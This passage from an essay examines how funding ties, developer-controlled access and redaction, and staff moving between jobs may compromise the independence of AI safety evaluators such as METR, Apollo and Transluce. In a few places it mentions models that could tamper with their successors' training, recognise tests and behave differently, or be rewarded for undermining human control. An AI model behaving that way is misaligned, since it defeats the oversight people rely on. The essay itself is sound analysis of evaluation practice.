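The field has already lost a major donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for work on AI risk until FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants. FTX's stake in Anthropic, bought for $500 million, sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025). The AI shares gained value while the rest of the donor's business failed, so a grantee that checks only its donors' AI holdings could miss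 the larger danger.

Redwood's accounts show how much a few large grants can change an organisation's income, even without a market crash. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from its tax filings that Redwood had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, largely from savings, and Coefficient's $36 million arrived the following year. The filings do not name the donors, and the drop may only reflect when Redwood recorded a multi-year grant. An organisation with this pattern of income is highly exposed to a single decision by one funder.

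Once the restrictions on sales expire, a funder can reduce the exposure by selling Anthropic shares and buying a broad mix of investments, which was much harder while the company was private. If the funder in the example had first cut its holding from half its assets to a tenth, the same 60% fall would have cost the grantee 2.4% of its budget. The funder would give up any further rise in the shares it sold. A donor who expects AI companies to keep growing may find that hard to accept, but keeping the shares leaves more of the grantee's future income dependent on the share price of the company it studies.

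METR has spread its funding across more sources than most. Its first large institutional funding, announced in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a collaborative fund housed at the conference organisation TED. METR said in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that the money would pay for testing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents. It now also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street among its funders. According to METR's *Updates*, its $71 million in recent commitments will pay for risk assessments and incident investigations, among other projects. The donors' fortunes still matter until the committed money arrives. But Pew and Packard are old foundations built on oil and computer wealth respectively, and the collapse of one AI developer would probably not ruin either.

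### Whether donors with shares get kinder reports

A funder that held all its assets in Anthropic shares might have to cut its grants when the price fell, even if it wanted the harshest possible criticism of the company. The donor's shareholding would lead a grantee to soften a report only if the donor cared about the share price and the grantee believed that its next grant depended on sparing the company.

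Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the ties between AI companies, charities and evaluators are enough on their own to damage trust. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all of them. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity between them and their inspectors were called "Carboniferous Giving". He suggests that evaluators with such ties do not appear independent, even by the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy.

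Defenders point out that Moskovitz and Tuna gave their stake to a non-profit. This answers part of the charge, because someone who can't keep the gains has much less reason to protect the share price. Moskovitz has also said publicly that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down", an unusual position for a shareholder to take in the week of a record listing. But the non-profit's spending power still depends on the shares, and a donor might want the price to rise because of the good the money could do. Bak-Coleman anticipated this defence and replied that he objects to the structure and how it looks, whatever the individuals intend. He is right about how it looks, and the couple made it look worse by not naming the non-profit. However, he does not identify any report that was altered because of a donor's shares.

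The other main defence is that these donors pay for criticism of companies they own shares in. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates the safety practices of twelve AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has marked Anthropic down three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it calculates the ratings. The falling scores are good evidence that SaferAI does not simply flatter Anthropic. The ranking is harder to interpret, because Anthropic may deserve first place. Comparing SaferAI's ratings with those of a group not funded by an Anthropic investor would be more informative than either the falling scores or the ranking alone.

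People inside the network also criticise Anthropic harshly. Bak-Coleman uses Guidelight, a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, as an example of entanglement between industry, donors and evaluators. Yet its co-founder Steven Adler told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". That remark is hard to explain as an effort to please Anthropic's shareholders. But it is weak evidence of how Guidelight's published standards would treat the company, and those standards are a better place to look for bias.

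A donor who holds shares in an AI company may not gain from lenient evaluations. A damning report on OpenAI could send customers to Anthropic and raise the value of Anthropic's shares, so Redwood's funders might in theory have gained from a severe account of the Hugging Face breach. But such an account could also have scared investors away from all AI companies, including Anthropic. Berger denies that Coefficient takes sides, and told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Since nobody can predict whether a harsh report would help or hurt these donors, a reader who suspects bias should compare how the same evaluator treats several developers.

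METR refuses some of this money. According to Barnes, it once accepted gifts from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, and kept such gifts below half of its funding. It now bans gifts from these employees, including gifts made at their direction, as when an Anthropic engineer tells a donor-advised fund to send METR a cheque. The ban costs METR more each year as the employees who care most about its work become richer.

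The ban, at least as METR briefly states it to donors, covers employees but not investors such as Tallinn, and it does not mention people who have left a developer but kept their shares. METR also accepts money from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, whose own staff choose the recipients. If an Anthropic employee gives to such a fund without naming METR, and the fund then supports METR, the employee has not directed the gift. That is a sensible place to draw the line if the worry is pressure from a particular donor, since the donor might not even know where the money went. It gives METR less protection against a fall in Anthropic's shares, which would still shrink the pooled fund.

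### Donors' influence over which questions get funded

A donor with no shares in any developer can still shape the field by choosing which questions to fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient and its predecessor have supplied 30 to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. The essay quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety group that Coefficient turned down for $1 million, describing a field with "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The founder is not neutral, having been refused funding, but funders and successful grantees have also complained about the concentration, and Coefficient itself has published an appeal for more funders to enter the field.

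Coefficient also helps decide which organisations exist. In a May 2026 hiring notice, it described looking for gaps in the field, then recruiting founders and starting projects to fill them, and said that one new employee would direct more than $30 million in their first year. An evaluator that begins this way will tend to share its funder's view of which dangers matter, because the funder chose the danger before choosing the founder.

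Coefficient's funding choices seem to follow from its philosophy more than from its investments. Berger told Smith that the organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago, when few people worried about it, because a low probability of an enormous outcome justified the attention. Research on losing control of AI systems fits that reasoning well. A study of how chatbots affect wages or loneliness fits it less well, and its author may have to find funding elsewhere, even though neither kind of research is obviously better for Anthropic's share price. Coefficient's influence on research would therefore probably continue even if every donor sold their shares.

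The number of donors is growing. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna said that Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from people other than her and Moskovitz. That is roughly a fifth of its total for the year. Pollard reports that Berger has said there is plenty of room for other organisations and that he does not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told Pollard that effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good per dollar, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

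Having more donors does not necessarily make funding decisions more independent. If ten new donors give through Coefficient, the same staff still select the grantees. If most of those donors work at Anthropic, the field also becomes more dependent on the value of Anthropic's shares. Money from outside the AI industry, with separate staff deciding how to spend it, would help most.

Such money is scarce, which is the best argument for taking what is available. Berger told Smith that an organisation like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". In his view, governments move too slowly, their AI institutes have struggled to keep staff, and companies should not regulate themselves. An organisation that turned down every donor with AI shares might have to close, and the public would then lose its reports, whether or not they were biased. But scarcity is a much weaker reason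 for keeping the source of a gift secret. A foundation could, at almost no cost, publish the percentage of its assets that it holds in each developer, and its grantees could print that figure in every report on the company concerned.

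## Access that developers can grant, limit or withdraw

Even an evaluator with no financial tie to any developer needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model or read internal records. The developer can refuse, or set conditions that affect what the public learns. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a useful example because METR published many of the conditions alongside its findings.

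### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A developer first decides whom to invite and what they may examine, and the access it grants can be narrow. METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. For one of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence in the report, but they had little chance of finding evidence that Anthropic had left out.

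The November assessment went much deeper, examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems build better AI systems, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can make them safe. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in roughly 28 person-weeks in total. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

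*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For those models, METR had to rely at least partly on performance figures that Anthropic supplied.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

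Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

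Access to unreleased models affected these results. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores made that argument hard to defend. They also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, to about 1.9. An evaluator that had refused Anthropic's conditions would not have had this evidence.

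### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted material.

According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark estimate in some detail, but must largely trust METR on the more alarming conclusion that little stands in the way of further acceleration. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger than its public one, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very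 uncertain about it. Publishing this evidence would have let other researchers argue for a different interpretation.

Anthropic removed evidence but let METR publish the worrying conclusions. This fits Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to keep useful details from competitors better than it fits critics' usual suspicion that developers redact bad news. But almost any good evidence about what speeds up AI research would be useful to a competitor, so an exception for commercially valuable information covers most of what an evaluator would need to show on this subject.

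Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra had argued for a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), writing in a personal capacity although she works at METR. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists need only trust them not to lie and can judge the rest for themselves. She also says developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for which METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment are much less able to interpret its findings.

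### Where METR disagreed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private figures that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

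The two figures differ by less than 2%, so METR was objecting to the impression Anthropic's wording gave. METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. She concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic could have tried to remove the comparison with its private report, which was non-public and mildly embarrassing, but let METR publish it. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not use redaction to avoid criticism, although outsiders would not be able to see any criticism it removed.

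Anthropic had an even stronger power over the lightweight review that METR published in October, because it could veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its feedback but changed none of their conclusions during its review of the text. A veto can still affect a draft if the authors avoid points they expect the company to reject, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic has since given up this power over METR's risk analyses, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the terms announced that month.

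### The May report and the silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 examined the danger that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. It assessed the risk as it stood between 16 February and 16 March. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

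METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. Less of the key evidence was therefore missing from the May report than from the November one.

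The May exercise allowed any company to withdraw silently. Suppose six developers join a similar exercise and the evaluator finds serious failings at two of them. If those two withdraw, the public reads about four companies without serious failings and never learns that a third of the original group had them. The companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave, so silent exits can make the industry look safer even if everything published is true. This example is hypothetical, and four major developers did stay to the end in May.

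METR could not make anyone take part, and a nervous company might have refused to join without the option to withdraw silently. The public would then have learned nothing about the company either, and the company would not have received a private report that might help it fix its problems. The option therefore does the most harm when the company would have joined without it.

An evaluator can reduce that harm by naming the participants before an assessment starts. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, did this in November when it announced an assessment of OpenAI some weeks before the work was due to begin. If OpenAI ended the arrangement early, people would notice that the promised report had not appeared.

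METR left weak claims that were unflattering to the companies out of the May report. How this affected the report depends on whether METR was just as quick to drop weak claims that flattered the companies, which no company had a reason to complain about.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He acknowledged that Anthropic's own model cards and risk reports were not enough, even at hundreds of pages, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed this remark as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. Also on 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators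 "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems.

The Hugging Face breach in July strengthened the case for such access. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that this method could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A developer may use a model internally long before selling it, and a misaligned model could do damage in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all internal use, and nobody can learn about those by testing the model alone. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

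Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. The argument about internal use is still hard to answer, because an evaluator who arrives just before release cannot prevent harm that internal use has already caused.

Six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluations, published an open letter about what embedding should involve. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

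1. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and should be able to speak promptly to the company's board. Redaction should be time-limited and should protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
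4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or otherwise. Evaluators also need funding that would survive such a dispute.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff, except where customers' or other outsiders' sensitive data is involved.

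Some signatories lead organisations that would do this work, so they were partly asking for better terms for themselves. The conditions they asked for would still leave developers considerable power. Anthropic wanted to keep information from competitors, and much of what it removed from METR's report would probably count as intellectual property, so the third condition might have allowed many of the same redactions.

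Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that some evidence had to stay private because it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions with reasons. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

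Most of METR's eleven-week assessment took place before that announcement, so its limits may not show how the newer arrangement will work.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The four arrangements differ considerably. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also introduced protocols on matters such as publication, disputes and conflicts of interest.

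Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether such behaviour appears in tests or internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. It will publish two reports.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed limits on access and resources. This gives it more freedom than a list of approved questions would, though OpenAI helped to decide which run METR would study. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

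Goodfire's work is harder to describe as independent evaluation. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main audience and will use the findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the work looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but outsiders may still wonder whether a company OpenAI considered buying is the best one to judge OpenAI.

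The fullest published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI will not pay Transluce, but will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. Each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many records of earlier test runs. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

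Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is probably the most serious restriction. Apollo's main argument for embedding was that the worst failures may occur inside a company before release. If Transluce finds such a failure in an internal model, it can tell OpenAI but not the public. By comparison, METR's published estimate for Anthropic used scores from unreleased models.

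The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also raise disputes directly with the committee. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It will document its conditions using AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations.

### Employee-level access and staff conversations

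Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

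A developer can limit evaluators' conversations with its staff. Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns in an approved conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

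Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor failed for two days. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm the failure, or look for it in the records. If OpenAI declines and Apollo cannot access the records, Apollo cannot publish the claim. It can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

The rule has some merit, because an engineer may misremember or have incomplete information, and a formal statement makes it easier to hold the company responsible for errors. But asking for confirmation tells OpenAI what Apollo has heard and perhaps who said it, a risk that an employee with a serious concern is likely to notice. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved face a clearer obstacle, and they may include the people most willing to criticise its work.

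OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also has a reason to be more careful with evaluators than with employees, since evaluators intend to publish, but Altman must have known this when he made his promise in September.

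Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and notes that no one forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right for now. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. The two have not yet settled its details, so Transluce will be finishing its first report at about the time it needs OpenAI's agreement on the next one. Even without a threat from OpenAI, Transluce could see that a harsh report could make that negotiation harder.

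### Whether developers act on the findings

Access is of limited use if a company ignores what evaluators tell it. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a modest example of an evaluator getting a company to make changes. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

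METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the further private material Anthropic gave it: an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster research, and details of the survey. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report, and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes.

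Publishing both reviews was good practice, because readers could see METR's judgement before Anthropic responded. But a company can easily correct a report. Anthropic had already released the model by then, so the episode does not show whether it would delay a release or stop a training run because an evaluator objected. A case in which an evaluator objected before a release and the developer had to decide whether to go ahead would be much better evidence.

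Findings can also influence a company through other people. NPR reported that METR's November assessment prompted calls for new rules on AI systems that build better AI. The committee that receives Transluce's unredacted findings could also pressure OpenAI's management, though Transluce does not say the committee must act or reply.

### Whether evaluators lend companies legitimacy

A developer that invites a respected evaluator gains some of that evaluator's credibility, even if the evaluator sees very little. Most people will hear that independent experts examined the company and will never read the terms of access. A government might also see less need to require access by law if developers already appear to offer it. On this view, a careful evaluator with poor access can do more harm than a careless one, because people are more inclined to trust the careful one.

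OpenAI's announcement gives the objection some support. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented the four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He adds that some former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable. An evaluator that shared their view could have refused to take part, but OpenAI might then have chosen a less demanding replacement.

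Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies, because their safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator that certified a vague claim would make it sound more precise than it was. She would prefer evaluators to investigate open questions and publish evidence.

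Evaluators mostly answer the objection by being open about their limits. Apollo considers its right to explain what it could not examine, which it calls "meta-transparency", essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce and the Forum both describe embedded evaluation as a supplement to other forms of oversight, not a substitute. Cotra argues that published evidence also exposes weak evaluators, which makes it harder for developers to benefit from hiring friendly ones.

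This is a reasonable answer for specialists, who will read the terms and notice what is missing. It is less useful to everyone else, since a company can mention METR in one sentence while METR needs several pages to explain its redactions. Evaluators could help those readers by requiring any company that cites their work to state the main limits in the same place. They could also publish, in advance, the conditions under which they would withdraw, since a developer has little reason to improve its terms for an evaluator it expects to accept almost any terms.

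## Staff who move between developers, funders and evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a developer sit near people who do similar work for much higher pay. Some evaluators used to hold those jobs, and others hope to get them. This movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that oversee or study it is usually called the revolving door.

An evaluator who wants a job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it, most obviously when they are already discussing one. An evaluator who used to work at a developer may still own its shares or feel loyal to old colleagues. Even without such ties, an evaluator may see things much as the developer's staff do. ProMarket describes how this could happen at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. SEC lawyers deal constantly with companies' defence lawyers and often move to their firms, but seldom meet the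 lawyers who sue companies for investors. They may therefore absorb the defence lawyers' hostility to investors' lawsuits without anyone offering them anything.

Each of these influences needs its own remedy. Making staff wait before they change jobs reduces the influence of a possible future job, and having them sell their shares removes a financial interest, but neither measure changes their outlook.

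### Moves in both directions

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) from early 2019 until the end of October 2025. He came to lead the team that examined the beliefs about AI behind its funding priorities. He then joined Anthropic to help write the constitution that describes the character and values its model Claude should have.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also wanted first-hand experience of what he had long written about. He was unsure about the decision. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but also that advanced AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important part in causing this. He agreed that if too many safety researchers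 worked at one company, they might start to think alike or hesitate to criticise it, and he accepted that his move added to the problem.

Before joining Anthropic, he negotiated what he could publish. The company must approve anything he writes about his work there. He can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the company's communications staff informally updated.

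A reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking shares in Anthropic. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, because a decision in favour of safety could cost shareholding employees a lot of money. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. He wanted to be able to donate, but also mentioned security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. Another Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that the shares biased him far less than his social circle and his stable, high-status job did. Someone answered that people do not notice everything that influences them, which applies to the shares as well as to his social circle and job.

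Carlsmith's move is poor evidence that the hope of a job had softened his earlier work, which included long reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive their developers. It is better evidence that the field's largest funder and the developer share an outlook, since he could go from one to the other without changing his mind about much. Others have taken similar routes. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, left to study AI risks at a think tank (Open Philanthropy, *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*) and has since joined Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra wrote reports on AI for Open Philanthropy before she worked at METR.

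People also leave developers to set up organisations that judge those companies. Steven Adler, once a safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight with Page Hedley, who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Former employees often know best where to look for problems, and some become fierce critics. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, joined the protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Adler's harsh criticism of Anthropic is a less useful test of whether former staff stay loyal to their old employer, because his was OpenAI, Anthropic's rival.

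Former staff may also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that those who refused could lose all the shares they had earned, probably worth millions of dollars. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, more than 500 people may have signed. OpenAI has since dropped these terms, but while they applied, a former employee's silence was not reliable evidence of approval.

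### Bak-Coleman's map of the evaluators

In November 2026 Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of the ties among AI companies, effective altruist charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can trace each connection to its source. A simpler version links billionaires, companies, charities and evaluators.

Bak-Coleman's main example of someone who has moved between these groups is Hedley. Between OpenAI and Guidelight, Hedley was a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre, ran the AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy and co-founded a forecasting institute. Bak-Coleman also points to Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

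Bak-Coleman describes the map as "by no means exhaustive". He used AI extensively to build it and asked readers to report mistakes. He also acknowledges exceptions among the Forum's members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group.

A larger problem is that the map combines ties that have different effects. Hedley once worked for a developer, whereas the ties Bak-Coleman lists for Dattani connect two evaluators, METR and Transluce. Those ties may lead the two to share assumptions, but they give no developer influence over either. The map also has no comparison group. Any young field that needs rare skills will have people who have worked for several of its organisations, so it would help to know whether AI evaluation is more closely knit than, say, nuclear inspection was at a similar age.

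The map is still useful for seeing where an evaluator's staff came from. It would be more useful if it also recorded which of them still hold shares in a former employer. Few outsiders could find that out, but evaluators could ask their staff and publish the answers.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

A developer can also acquire an evaluator's whole staff by buying the company. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors and has Anthropic among its backers. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, its leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about a purchase or a partnership, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher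 now at Goodfire, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly declined to sell because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. But a sale for more than $5 billion would be worth far more to its owners than any evaluation contract, and they remain free to accept a later offer. An evaluator that expects an offer from a developer has much the same reason to stay on good terms with it as an employee who hopes for a job there. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also backs Goodfire. The two interests might bias Goodfire's evaluations in opposite directions, but a reader can't assume they cancel out.

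The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks that developers not own the evaluators they embed. An evaluator could go further and agree not to discuss a sale to a developer during an assessment or for a fixed time afterwards. Non-profits such as METR and Transluce have no shareholders who could profit from a sale, although a developer could still hire their staff one by one.

### Evidence from patents, credit ratings and securities law

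Nobody seems to have measured whether AI evaluators go easier on developers that later hire them. Economists have studied the question in other fields, with mixed results.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examined more than a million US patent applications. Many patent examiners leave government after a few years to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. These examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve 50 of 100 applications would therefore approve about 56 to 59 if they came from a future employer.

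The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical area, so the examiners probably had not just picked easy cases. They were also 6.2 to 11% more generous to other firms in their eventual employer's ZIP code, where they might also have hoped to work. They were most lenient in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to future employers later received 21 to 27% fewer citations, which suggests the examiners had lowered their standards.

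Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They used other agencies' ratings to estimate what each company's rating would have been without the job move. Before leaving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but showed no sign of inflating those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at a modest 10% or so of a standard deviation.

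The hope of a job can also improve an analyst's work. In *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), Elisabeth Kempf estimated that ratings became 38 to 44% more accurate when an analyst's chance of being hired by an underwriting investment bank rose by one standard deviation. Kempf also found some evidence of capture, so the same ambition may make analysts more careful in general but too lenient towards one company.

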